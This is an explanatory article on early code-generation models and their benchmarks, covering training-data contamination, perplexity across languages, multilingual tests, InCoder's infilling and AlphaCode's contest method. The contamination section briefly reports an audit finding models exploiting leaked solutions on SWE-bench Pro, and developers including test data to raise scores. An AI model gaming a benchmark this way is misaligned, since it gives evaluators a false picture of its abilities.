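Better tests don't help if the answers were in a model's training data. This is unlikely for Codex and EleutherAI's models on HumanEval, because their training data dates from before OpenAI published the problems in July 2021. The GitHub downloads for PolyCoder, CodeGen's BigPython and InCoder came later and could have included copies of the problems. Meta removed some test sources from InCoder's data, but copies may remain in other people's projects.

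To assess the risk, Austin and colleagues at Google searched their training data for lines from the MBPP solutions. For 32 of the 974 problems, more than half the lines of the solution appeared in a single document, and for 91.5 percent, only one or two lines did. Li and colleagues at DeepMind instead separated their data by date. AlphaCode's training data ended on 14 July 2021, the validation problems appeared between then and 20 September, and the final test problems came after that. They also confirmed that copying whole solutions from the training data would not have solved any validation problem.

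The date is the stronger safeguard, because a search for identical lines misses reworded copies. *TRACER* (2026) gives the example of a bracket-matching benchmark task that also appears, reworded, in a corpus used for the later stages of training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test problems reach a model. Developers may download the benchmark's own files along with other repositories, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, fine-tune on exercises that resemble the test, or include the test on purpose to get a better score.

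In *Beyond Passing Tests*, which includes a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) notes that researchers have since found substantial overlap between popular code tests and public training corpora, and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. In Kadam's own experiments, several techniques meant to improve code quality lowered strong models' scores on the extended HumanEval, in one case by almost 10 points, but made no clear difference to correctness on contest problems published after the models were trained. One possible explanation is that the models have partly memorized the HumanEval answers, and that unusual instructions disrupt their recall.

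### Where HumanEval stands in 2026

HumanEval no longer distinguishes between the best models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 88 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and 76 percent with the extended tests. Kadam describes the extended version as probably contaminated, with scores near the maximum, and useful mainly for comparison with older work. Developers still use HumanEval to test models at an early stage of training. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pre-training, includes HumanEval, its extended version and MBPP among its tests.

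Its successors have also quickly become less useful. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from software projects, and a model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. The best system reached 97 percent by September 2026, but OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it in February, citing growing contamination. All the leading models OpenAI tried could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. At least 59 percent of the often-failed tasks it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but a later audit found models exploiting leaked solutions there too.

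LiveCodeBench uses DeepMind's method of separating problems by date and adds new contest problems over time. This protects a test only while someone keeps updating it, and the latest version ends in April 2025, before many current models were trained. Another approach is to write new tasks from scratch, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, but on a much larger scale. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks in 91 software projects, with hand-written checks. It was one of the tests that developers most often reported when they launched leading models in 2026. An independent judge disputed the result in 1.4 percent of DeepSWE runs and 32.4 percent of SWE-bench Pro runs.

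## Which programming languages could the models write?

The models were trained on one to 28 programming languages, but most of the tests of 2021 and 2022 were in Python. A list of a model's training languages does not show how well it could write each one. For languages other than Python, researchers first checked how well the models predicted existing code, and from August 2022 they also ran programs that the models wrote.

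### Languages in the training data

| Model | Languages in the code it was trained on | Python's share of that code, by size |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (research models) | Python | 100% |
| CodeParrot | Python | 100% |
| CodeGen-Multi | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | 16% |
| CodeGen-Mono | The same six, then more Python | 49% |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | No fixed list | About 6% |
| PolyCoder | Twelve | 6% |
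| AlphaCode | Twelve | 8% |
| InCoder | 28 | 33% |
| PaLM | 24 | Not given |

Narang and Chowdhery don't give a number of languages for PaLM in their announcement. Google's full paper gives 24, including HTML and XML, which describe documents and data rather than programs.

A model's list of languages can include some with very little training data. Xu and colleagues had only 1.8 GB of Scala for PolyCoder, from 1,497 repositories. Many of InCoder's 28 languages probably had little data too, because Meta chose repositories mainly for their Python and JavaScript.

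### Predicting code in twelve languages

Xu and colleagues compared six models in PolyCoder's twelve languages using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, one that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 25 percent has a perplexity of 4.

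Models split text into tokens differently, which makes ordinary perplexities hard to compare. Suppose one model treats the name `total_price` as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent. Another splits the name in two and gives each half 50 percent. Both give the whole name a probability of 25 percent, but the first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2. To make the models comparable, Xu and colleagues had each one calculate the probability of a whole file with its own tokens, then averaged over the number of tokens counted by Pygments, a program that splits up code for syntax highlighting. Pygments counts `total_price` as one token, so both models in the example would have a perplexity of 4.

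The test used 100 random files per language from GitHub repositories. The team left out repositories in the Pile because EleutherAI had trained its models on them. The Codex model in the table is code-davinci-001. Lower scores are better.

| Language | Codex (API) | PolyCoder 2.7B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | CodeParrot 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.37 | 19.23 |
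| C# | 1.72 | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 7.16 |
| C++ | 1.95 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 2.47 | 2.32 | 8.48 |
| Go | 1.39 | 2.57 | 2.19 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 10.00 |
| Java | 1.94 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 6.79 |
| JavaScript | 2.17 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 9.23 |
| PHP | 1.98 | 3.70 | 3.61 | 2.81 | 2.45 | 19.91 |
| Python | 1.47 | 3.18 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Ruby | 1.39 | 3.96 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 2.89 | 14.26 |
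| Rust | 1.96 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 8.68 |
| Scala | 1.75 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 12.91 |
| TypeScript | 2.40 | 3.61 | 3.90 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 12.54 |

PolyCoder came first in C, just ahead of GPT-NeoX-20B. Codex came first in the other eleven languages, often by a wide margin. In Python, its score of 1.47 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 68 percent, compared with 31 percent for PolyCoder. CodeParrot, trained only on Python, did reasonably well in that language, but its score of 19.23 in C means it typically gave the right token a probability of only 5 percent.

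Xu and colleagues warn that Codex's scores may overstate its ability. The test files may have been in the training data for code-davinci-001, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

"A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code" attributes PolyCoder's C result to its training data, in which C and the closely related C++ were the two largest languages. But PolyCoder was trained on 52 GB of C++ and 55 GB of C, and in C++ it did worse than every model except CodeParrot. The paper gives three possible reasons why Codex did better in C++: the language is more complex than C, Codex could process 4,096 tokens at once compared with PolyCoder's 2,048, and OpenAI may have trained Codex on more C++. The last two don't explain why GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size as PolyCoder, also did better in C++.

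Another possibility is that the C files were unusual. C was Codex's worst language of the twelve, and GPT-Neo did far worse in it than in C++. With only 100 files per language, a few odd ones could affect the results.

The three EleutherAI models were trained on the same corpus, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of size. Going from 2.7 billion to 6 billion parameters lowered perplexity in every language. Going to 20 billion lowered it considerably further in C and PHP but hardly at all in Go, Java, Rust, Scala and TypeScript. Xu and colleagues suggest that 6 billion parameters were enough for those five languages, given the amount of data. They also observe that PolyCoder seems to beat GPT-Neo in the same languages, which might mean that training on code alone is sufficient for them. However, of those five, PolyCoder beat GPT-Neo only in Rust, Scala and TypeScript, and the difference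 in perplexity for Scala was only 0.01.

### Predicting C and writing C

PolyCoder's first place in C is for perplexity, which doesn't show that it writes better C programs than Codex. Perplexity covers everything in a file, including licence notices, lists of imported libraries and standard declarations. Predicting these well can lower a model's perplexity but is little help in solving a problem. A single wrong token can also make a program fail while barely changing the perplexity of a long file. For example, if a loop's condition should be `i < n` and the model writes `i <= n`, the program may crash.

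Xu and colleagues found that perplexity in Python tracked the models' HumanEval scores, and they recommend using it to estimate performance with little computation. That works for the strongest models in their study but not for the weakest. CodeParrot predicted Python slightly better than GPT-Neo and PolyCoder did, yet it solved fewer HumanEval problems than either.

Running C programs written by each model would compare them directly, but neither of the two multi-language tests described below includes C. Google did test PaLM-Coder on DeepFix, which requires a model to repair broken C programs so that they compile. According to Narang and Chowdhery, 82.1 percent of the repaired programs compiled, compared with 71.7 percent for the previous best system. A program that compiles can still give wrong answers, though.

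### Translating HumanEval into 18 languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages: Bash, C++, C#, D, Go, Java, JavaScript, Julia, Lua, Perl, PHP, R, Racket, Ruby, Rust, Scala, Swift and TypeScript.

Translating a whole program automatically is hard, but a test problem doesn't need a solution, because writing one is the model's job. The team therefore only had to translate the function's first line, the description, the data types and the unit tests. They wrote a small translation program for each language, typically about 200 lines long. In JavaScript, the HumanEval problem about odd numbers in even positions would look roughly like this:

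```javascript
// Return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions.
// >>> solution([5, 8, 7, 1])
// 12
function solution(lst){
```

The test `assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12` becomes `assert.deepEqual(solution([5, 8, 7, 1]), 12)`, which compares lists item by item, as Python does.

Perl has no separate values for true and false, so in the Perl problem descriptions the team replaced Python's "True" with 1 and "False" with an empty string. They dropped three HumanEval problems that relied on extra Python functions, and up to five more had no equivalent in some languages. They left out C because it lacks natural counterparts to Python's data types. For MBPP, they removed the tests from the prompt.

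They tested the largest InCoder, the largest CodeGen-Multi and code-davinci-002, a newer Codex model than the one Xu and colleagues had used. They didn't test PolyCoder, noting that its makers had warned it might not be suited to turning English into code.

Codex solved 45.9 percent of the Python problems in HumanEval with a single attempt, and about 48 percent of the JavaScript ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It also scored above 40 percent in C++, Java, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust, Scala and Lua. Lua accounts for only 0.2 percent of GitHub activity but was Codex's ninth-best language. Codex was much weaker in D, R and Racket.

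CodeGen solved 19.2 percent of the Python problems. It did best in the languages Salesforce had trained it on, and almost as well in TypeScript, which is an extension of JavaScript. It solved almost none of the Ruby problems. InCoder, the weakest of the three, did best in Python on HumanEval, but on MBPP it did better in JavaScript, TypeScript and PHP than in Python.

Codex's mistakes in Racket, a language used mostly in teaching and research, show what can happen when a model is trained on little code in a language. It used the keyword `return`, which exists in Python but not in Racket. It also sometimes stopped writing code and began a web page or a document in Markdown, a simple format for styling text. Racket files start with the line `#lang racket`, and Markdown headings also start with a number sign, which may explain this mistake.

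Small changes to the prompt also affected the scores. Writing the description as one multi-line comment instead of several single-line ones raised Codex's Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1. In Perl, leaving out a line that named the function's inputs lowered the score by 8 points. A gap of two or three points between languages may therefore come from the translation rather than the model.

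Cassano and colleagues found no strong correlation between these results and the Codex perplexities that Xu and colleagues had published. JavaScript and TypeScript were two of Codex's best languages for writing programs, but they had the highest perplexity of the languages in both studies. Go had one of the lowest, but Codex wrote it less well than Python. The two teams used different versions of Codex, which weakens the comparison. Some languages are also more predictable than others. Go programmers, for example, often repeat the same few lines for handling errors, which makes Go easy for any model to predict. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to which language a model writes best, though it may still help compare two models in one language.

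### Codex's undisclosed languages

Chen and colleagues describe a model that OpenAI trained on Python files, yet the API models handled Ruby, Go and JavaScript well. Some of this ability could have come from GPT-3, whose web text included snippets of code, and some from other languages inside Python files. But CodeParrot, which was trained only on Python files, had a perplexity (lower is better) of 14.26 in Ruby and 10.00 in Go, while Codex had 1.39 in both. OpenAI therefore almost certainly trained its API models on large amounts of code in other languages, as Xu and colleagues suspected.

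Undisclosed training data limits what outsiders can learn from the API models' results. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much JavaScript Codex was trained on, so a researcher can't cite its JavaScript score as evidence that learning Python helps a model write JavaScript. Codex's ability to write Lua may likewise come from related languages or from a lot of Lua in the training data.

Test problems in the training data are another concern. Cassano and colleagues point out that code-davinci-002 may have trained on Python solutions to HumanEval, but that their translations of the benchmark into other languages were new. The model did about as well in several of these languages as in Python, so they conclude that any overlap had a negligible effect. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that had memorised a Python solution might be able to translate it into another language.

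### Does training on several languages help?

*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2022) examines how training languages affect a model's ability to write each language. At each of four sizes, a team at Amazon trained one model only on Python, one only on Java, one only on JavaScript and one on all three, using 210 billion tokens per language. The team tested the models on MBXP, its own translation of MBPP into twelve other languages. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with one attempt per problem.

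| Parameters | Python: one language / three | Java: one language / three | JavaScript: one language / three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 8.1 / 6.4 | 4.4 / 5.6 | 7.5 / 6.9 |
| 672 million | 19.8 / 19.7 | 11.4 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 21.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 24.1 / 27.0 | 15.3 / 22.5 | 19.7 / 27.2 |
| 13 billion | 33.6 / 35.3 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 23.6 / 36.1 |

The smallest model did slightly worse in Python and JavaScript when it was trained on all three languages. From 2.7 billion parameters upwards, the three-language model was better in every language, and the gain was much larger in Java and JavaScript than in Python. However, the three-language model also had three times as much training in total. The experiment shows that adding other languages to a fixed amount of Python does no harm in a large model, but not whether a developer who only wants Python would do better to use the extra computation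 for more Python.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute the pattern to spillover, their term for code in one language that appears in another language's files. Python programs for websites, for instance, often contain pieces of JavaScript as text. The Python-only model could therefore write some JavaScript and Java, while the Java-only and JavaScript-only models solved almost no Python problems. The explanation also fits the small gain in Python from training on the other two languages, whose files probably contained little Python.

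The three-language models predicted unseen code in each language worse than the single-language models did, even where they solved more problems. Li and colleagues had reported a similar mismatch for AlphaCode. This is another reason not to treat PolyCoder's perplexity in C as strong evidence of how well it writes C.

The Amazon team also tested CodeGen before and after its final, Python-only stage. These are again percentages of MBXP problems solved with one attempt.

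| Language | 350 million parameters: before / after | 16.1 billion parameters: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.9 / 18.4 | 24.2 / 40.6 |
| Java | 8.2 / 1.9 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| JavaScript | 7.5 / 6.0 | 26.3 / 32.8 |
| C++ | 9.3 / 5.2 | 26.1 / 29.1 |
| Go | 6.4 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 10.5 |
| PHP | 0.8 / 1.4 | 10.4 / 18.9 |

After the extra Python training, the smallest model lost most of its ability in Java and Go. The largest model lost about a third of its Go score but little in Java, and it improved in JavaScript, C++ and PHP, although PHP was not among CodeGen's six languages. Apparently, a large model has enough capacity to learn more Python without forgetting much else, and some of what it learns, such as how to break down a problem, is useful in other languages.

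A model may get a very low score in a language it can write. The largest CodeGen-Multi solved only 3.5 percent of the Ruby problems, but 16.5 percent when the prompt began with three solved examples in Ruby. Functions in Ruby and Python both begin with `def`, and often the only difference in the first line is Python's colon at the end. Without the examples, the model tended to continue in Python.

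Narang and Chowdhery also attribute PaLM's performance in Python to transfer between languages. PaLM matched the 12-billion-parameter Codex in Python after training on far less Python code. This is weaker evidence of transfer than Amazon's, because PaLM was also 45 times as large and was trained on far more English text.

### Less common languages since 2025

The gap between how well models write common and less common languages has narrowed, partly because developers no longer rely only on existing code to train them. *Agnostics* (2025), by a group that includes several of MultiPL-E's creators, describes a way to train a model in a language with few examples. The model writes programs for many problems, software runs them, and the training rewards those that print the right output. Because the software checks only the output, the same problems and tests work for any language, and adding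 a language requires only a short file explaining how to compile and run its programs. The group used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. In these languages, it rivalled open-weight models with 16 to 70 billion parameters.

Tests have also moved from short functions to real software projects. SWE-bench Multilingual, published in 2025, contains 300 problem reports from projects in nine languages, including C, Ruby, Rust and PHP but not Python. Its creators found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 percent of them, compared with 63 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses only Python projects. By December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model solved about 70 percent and 73 percent, respectively. The gap between the two scores had shrunk from 20 points to about 3, though the tests contain different problems,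 so language may not explain the whole difference.

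## How did InCoder fill gaps in code, and how did AlphaCode solve contest problems?

Most of the models of 2021 and 2022 only continued a file from left to right, but InCoder and AlphaCode worked differently. Meta rearranged InCoder's training files so that the model could fill a gap using the code on both sides of it. DeepMind built software around AlphaCode's model to generate up to a million programs per contest problem and choose at most ten to submit.

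### Moving the gap to the end

InCoder is a decoder-only model, like Codex and PolyCoder. What Meta changed was the order of the text. Suppose the training corpus contains this function:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

Before training, software cuts out a random span, here the fourth line. It puts a marker in the gap and moves the span to the end of the file:

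```
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
[Mask]
            total += 1
    return total
[Mask]
        if letter in "aeiou":
[End]
```

The general form of the training sequence is:

[Left; Mask; Right; Mask; Span; End]

The first marker shows where the span belongs and the second shows where its text begins. By the time the model reaches the span, it has processed the code before and after the gap, so it can learn to use both. Fried and colleagues call this causal masking and took it from CM3, a model of web pages that some of them had published in January 2022.

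About half the files had a single gap and the rest had more, up to a limit of 256. Each gap started and ended at random points, so it could be a few tokens long or cover most of the file. Predictions of the gap markers didn't count in training, so that the model wouldn't produce them when writing ordinary code.

The same trick inserts code when someone uses the model. Software puts a marker at the programmer's cursor, repeats it after the last line, and gives the model this sequence to continue:

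[Left; Mask; Right; Mask]

The model writes the missing code until it produces the end marker, and the software moves that code back into the gap. This simple version wrongly suggested to the model that the gap should fill the rest of its 2,048-token window. Meta therefore added a second, unused marker after the right-hand code to suggest that more of the file was missing there. The model was then much better at stopping in the right place.

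### How much the code after the gap helps

To test infilling, Fried and colleagues removed lines from the reference solutions in HumanEval and ran the unit tests on the completed functions. A solution with five lines gives five single-line tasks and 15 multi-line tasks, one for each run of consecutive lines. The whole benchmark has 1,033 single-line and 5,815 multi-line tasks.

InCoder filled gaps in three ways. In the first, it used only the code before the gap. In the second, it wrote ten candidates from the code before the gap, and the software chose the one that made the whole function most probable. In the third, it used the code on both sides. The table gives the percentage of completed functions that passed.

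| Model and method | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder, code before the gap only | 48.2 | 24.9 |
| InCoder, best of ten candidates | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| InCoder, infilling | 69.0 | 38.6 |
| PLBART | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| code-cushman-001 | 53.1 | 30.8 |
| code-davinci-001 | 63.0 | 37.8 |

The first three rows are the best evidence for infilling because they all use the same model. The comparison even favours the first two methods, since the researchers cut their output to the correct number of lines, while with infilling the model had to predict where to stop. Infilling's advantage was largest when the gap came early in the function, with most of the code after it.

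InCoder is harder to compare with Codex. The two Codex models also saw the code on both sides of the gap, but through an improvised prompt that showed the function with a tag in the gap, asked the model to replace the tag, and then repeated the code up to that point. With this prompt, code-davinci-001 came within a point of InCoder on the multi-line tasks. It was also better than InCoder at writing whole functions, so InCoder's infilling training made up for its weaker general ability but gave it a clear lead only on single lines.

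Including the code after a gap helps InCoder most when that code determines what belongs in the gap. In Python, programmers can state on a function's first line what type of value it returns, such as a number or a list. InCoder gave the right type for 12 percent of 469 functions when given only the code before the type, and for 58 percent when also given the function's body. With the later code included, its accuracy at predicting variable names rose from 18 to 31 percent. Meta had not trained the model specifically for either task.

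Scoring whole programs sometimes worked better than infilling. In one test, the model had to choose between `min` and `max` for a gap in a program. Infilling the single word gave the right answer for 82 percent of the Python programs, compared with 88 percent when the researchers inserted each word and checked which complete program the model rated as more probable. One likely reason is that the gap can split a token. In JavaScript, for example, the tokenizer treats `Math.max(` as a single token, and cutting out only `max` breaks this familiar token into three pieces. Including more of the surrounding code in the gap raised the infilling score for Python to 86 percent.

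### Did infilling cost anything?

Fried and colleagues tested whether training partly on rearranged files makes a model worse at ordinary code. They trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same data, one with gaps and one without. The model trained with gaps solved 8 percent of HumanEval and 10.9 percent of MBPP, while the other solved 6 percent and 8.9 percent. The difference on HumanEval is only about three problems, so the result is better evidence that training with gaps did no visible harm than that it helped.

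OpenAI tested the same question on a larger scale in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the Python corpus OpenAI had used for Codex. They trained each size twice, once on ordinary files and once with about half the files rearranged, for 100 billion tokens each time. The two versions predicted ordinary code equally well and had the same HumanEval scores within the margin of error. A similar experiment on English text gave the same result.

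The researchers attribute this to how the files are cut. Moving the middle of a file to the end in effect creates three shorter texts, and the model still learns to predict every token in each from left to right.

There was a limit, however. Rearranging up to 90 percent of the files did no noticeable harm, but rearranging all of them made the model worse at predicting ordinary code, though not at solving HumanEval problems. As Fried and colleagues describe their method, every InCoder file had at least one gap, which puts it at this extreme. Their check compared scores on programming problems, so it could have missed a small cost of this kind. (Bavarian and colleagues give InCoder as an example of a low rate, around 15 percent, which doesn't match that description.)

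Adding the ability later took much more training, so developers who want infilling should include it in pre-training. Bavarian and colleagues took a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had trained on 100 billion tokens without gaps, and tried 16 ways of teaching it to infill. Only one caught up with a model that had trained with gaps from the start, and it took another 50 billion tokens. They suspect that the first model's way of relating distant parts of a file had become hard to change.

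### How OpenAI's method differed from InCoder's

OpenAI's method, fill-in-the-middle, also moves a span to the end of the file, but it uses only one gap per file. It can cut a file between any two characters, while Meta cut only between tokens. This matters when a programmer pauses halfway through a word, such as after `ret` in `return`, because a model trained only on gaps between whole tokens was never given a gap like this.

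Bavarian and colleagues tested this by cutting spans out of HumanEval solutions at random character positions. A 411-million-parameter model solved 32 percent of the tasks when trained on gaps cut between characters, 10 percent when trained on gaps cut between tokens, and 1.5 percent when trained only on whole missing lines. On Meta's single-line and multi-line tests, the three versions scored within about four points of each other, so those tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

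OpenAI's best 6.9-billion-parameter model solved 75.1 percent of the single-line tasks and 44.1 percent of the multi-line ones. It beat InCoder, which is about the same size, but it had trained on almost twice as many tokens, all of them Python. The two teams' test set-ups may also have differed, since OpenAI measured 91.6 percent for code-davinci-002 on the single-line tasks and Meta measured 87.4. That difference could account for much of the six-point gap between InCoder and OpenAI's model.

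InCoder was the first large generative code model that could fill arbitrary gaps and that outsiders could study closely. Fried and colleagues describe it as the first that could fill arbitrary gaps, but OpenAI had released code-davinci-002, which could also insert text, in March 2022, a month before the InCoder paper. OpenAI did not publish its research on the method until July, and it kept the model's weights private.

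Filling a gap is often harder than continuing a file, because the new text must connect to the code that follows. Bavarian and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a plausible continuation but did not stop where they should have. In ordinary generation, software can cut off the excess, but text meant to fill a gap is usually useless if it never connects to the code after it. They recommend generating several candidates and preferring those that the model finished with an end marker.

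### Infilling since 2022

Developers now build infilling into general code models instead of training separate models for it. *EFIM* (2025), a paper on running such models more efficiently, describes the usual training data as a mixture of rearranged and ordinary files, much as in OpenAI's experiments. Some rearranged files start with the code that precedes the gap, and others start with the code that follows it.

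The second order can save computation in a code editor. As a model processes text, software stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. A change to the text invalidates the stored results for everything after that point. Programmers mostly add code just before the cursor, so if the code after the gap comes first in the sequence, its results remain valid while they type. In OpenAI's tests, this order also gave slightly better infilling scores.

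The main use of infilling is autocomplete, where an editor suggests code at the cursor while the programmer types. Coding agents such as today's Codex more often change existing files by writing an edit command or a list of changed lines, which an ordinary left-to-right model can do.

### A contest problem for AlphaCode

Contest problems pose a different difficulty from HumanEval problems because they describe the desired result, often inside a story, and leave the contestant to find the method. A HumanEval description usually states what the function should do step by step, or nearly so. In DeepMind's CodeContests dataset, the median problem statement has 1,628 characters and the median solution has 606, both about four times as long as in HumanEval.

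Li and colleagues illustrate this with Backspace, a problem of medium difficulty from Codeforces. It gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s one letter at a time, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. That skips the letter and also deletes the last one still on the screen. The program has to print whether the person can end up with t. The statement includes four examples:

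| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `ababa` | `ba` | YES |
| `ababa` | `bb` | NO |
| `aaa` | `aaaa` | NO |
| `aababa` | `ababa` | YES |

Trying every combination of key presses would take far too long, since s can have 100,000 letters and the time limit is two seconds. AlphaCode found a fast method that starts from the end. This is a tidied version of the main part of its program, with s and t stored as lists of letters:

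```python
while s and t:
    if s[-1] == t[-1]:
        s.pop()
        t.pop()
    else:
        s.pop()
        if s:
            s.pop()
print("NO" if t else "YES")
```

If the last letters match, the program removes both and moves on. If they don't, the person must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, so the program removes that letter and the one before it. The answer is yes if every letter of t has a match.

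### Training the model that writes the programs

DeepMind pre-trained AlphaCode on GitHub code by cutting each file at a random point, giving the first part to the encoder, and training the decoder to generate the rest. It then fine-tuned the model on more than 13,000 contest problems, giving the encoder the problem statement and training the decoder to generate a contestant's program.

The dataset contains hundreds of programs per problem on average, and more than half are wrong. DeepMind kept the wrong ones and added a line to each problem statement marking the program as correct or incorrect. The model could then learn from both kinds, and when it solved a new problem, DeepMind always gave it the label for a correct solution. Other lines gave the programming language, the difficulty rating and tags for the type of method, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming, which builds an answer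 from the answers to smaller problems).

DeepMind also changed AlphaCode's training objective, using a version of GOLD, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability and largely ignores the rest. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every solution in the data, including unusual ones, but a contestant needs only one correct program. GOLD lets the model concentrate on solutions it can write well.

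### Making a million programs affordable

Generating many programs is slow mainly because of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. For each earlier token, the network stores keys, which it uses to find relevant tokens, and values, which hold the information it takes from them. A standard network has many attention "heads" working in parallel, each with its own keys and values. Moving all this data in and out of memory for every new token takes most of the time.

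In AlphaCode, several attention heads share keys and values. The 1.1-billion-parameter model has 11 heads sharing one set, and the largest model has 48 heads sharing 16 sets. Li and colleagues compared the 1.1-billion-parameter model with two alternatives of about the same size. The last column gives the percentage of CodeContests validation problems solved by generating 10,000 programs and submitting ten.

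| Design | Programs per second on one chip | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 4.74 | 17.3% |
| Separate keys and values for each head | 0.37 | 17.0% |
| Decoder only, with shared keys and values | 1.23 | 18.5% |

Sharing keys and values made generation about 13 times as fast with no loss of quality. At these rates, a single chip would take about two and a half days instead of a month to generate a million programs for one problem. The encoder-decoder design also improved speed, but the decoder-only model solved slightly more problems.

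### From a million programs to ten

For each problem, AlphaCode generated half its programs in Python and half in C++. The difficulty rating and tags are hidden during a contest, so DeepMind chose them at random for each program. This made the programs more varied. In one problem, the input is a prime number P of at least 5, and the program must find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. With the tag "brute force", the model tended to write a loop that searched for a pair. With "number theory", it more often used 2 and P − 1, which always work because both leave a remainder of 1. It solved the problem 29 times with "number theory" and 9 times with "brute force", in the same number of attempts.

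AlphaCode then ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that gave a wrong answer, which removed more than 99 percent of them. For about 8 percent of the validation problems, none of the largest model's million programs passed the examples.

Thousands of programs could remain for a single problem, and many of them were still wrong. In Backspace, for instance, a program that checks whether s ends with t gives the right answer for all four examples. It fails when s is `abc` and t is `a`. The answer there is yes, because the person can type `a` and `b` and then press Backspace instead of `c`, which leaves `a`.

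To tell such programs apart, DeepMind trained a second model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. It then ran all the remaining programs on these inputs and clustered those that gave the same outputs. Clustering doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, which are unknown for these inputs. An input such as `abc` and `a` would separate the programs that only check the ending from the correct ones.

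AlphaCode submitted up to ten programs, one from each cluster, in order from the largest cluster to the smallest. Starting with the largest worked best, probably because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Without clustering, the system could have used all ten submissions on versions of the same mistake.

### Results in contests

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. The researchers simulated taking part after the contests had ended and submitted the programs to Codeforces for judging. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 percent, slightly below the middle. Its results ranged from the top 21 percent in its best contest to the top 74 percent in its worst. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

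Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than that of 72 percent of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The researchers suggest that this result looks much better than AlphaCode's average ranking because stronger contestants compete more often, which makes the field in a typical contest stronger than recent users as a whole.

AlphaCode's ranking depends on how long it is assumed to take, because contestants lose points for slow answers and its speed depends on how many chips generate its programs. Its average ranking would have been in the top 48 percent with no time penalty and the top 77 percent with the largest possible penalty. AlphaCode also had a small advantage on problems with several correct outputs, because the researchers changed the example outputs to the most standard ones before filtering.

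The AlphaCode paper's introduction reports that the best system solved 34.2 percent of the CodeContests validation problems, with a million programs generated per problem. The test set is a fairer measure because DeepMind used the validation problems while developing the system. With 100,000 programs per problem, AlphaCode solved 29.6 percent of the test problems and 31.8 percent of the validation problems.

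### How much came from the model, and how much from sampling?

The validation results partly separate these effects. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with ten submissions for different numbers of generated programs. The 1.1-billion-parameter model appears first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with DeepMind's improvements, such as the correctness labels and GOLD. Only the last row uses clustering.

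| System | 1,000 programs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning | 6.7 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| 1.1 billion, improved fine-tuning | 12.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| 8.7 billion | 16.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 41.1 billion | 16.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 41.1 billion, with clustering | 21.0 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Generating a thousand times as many programs added 12 to 15 points in every row. That roughly doubled the largest model's score, but each tenfold increase raised it less than the one before. The improved fine-tuning added 5 to 7 points to the smallest model's score, depending on the number of programs, and clustering added 2 to 4 points to the largest model's.

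A better model can replace a great deal of sampling. The largest model solved about as many problems with 10,000 programs as the 1.1-billion-parameter one did with a million. If the computation needed to write a program rises in proportion to model size, the larger model used a little over a third as much, not counting training. Pre-training mattered even more. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained only on contest problems solved 7 percent with 10,000 programs, compared with 17.3 percent for one first trained on GitHub code.

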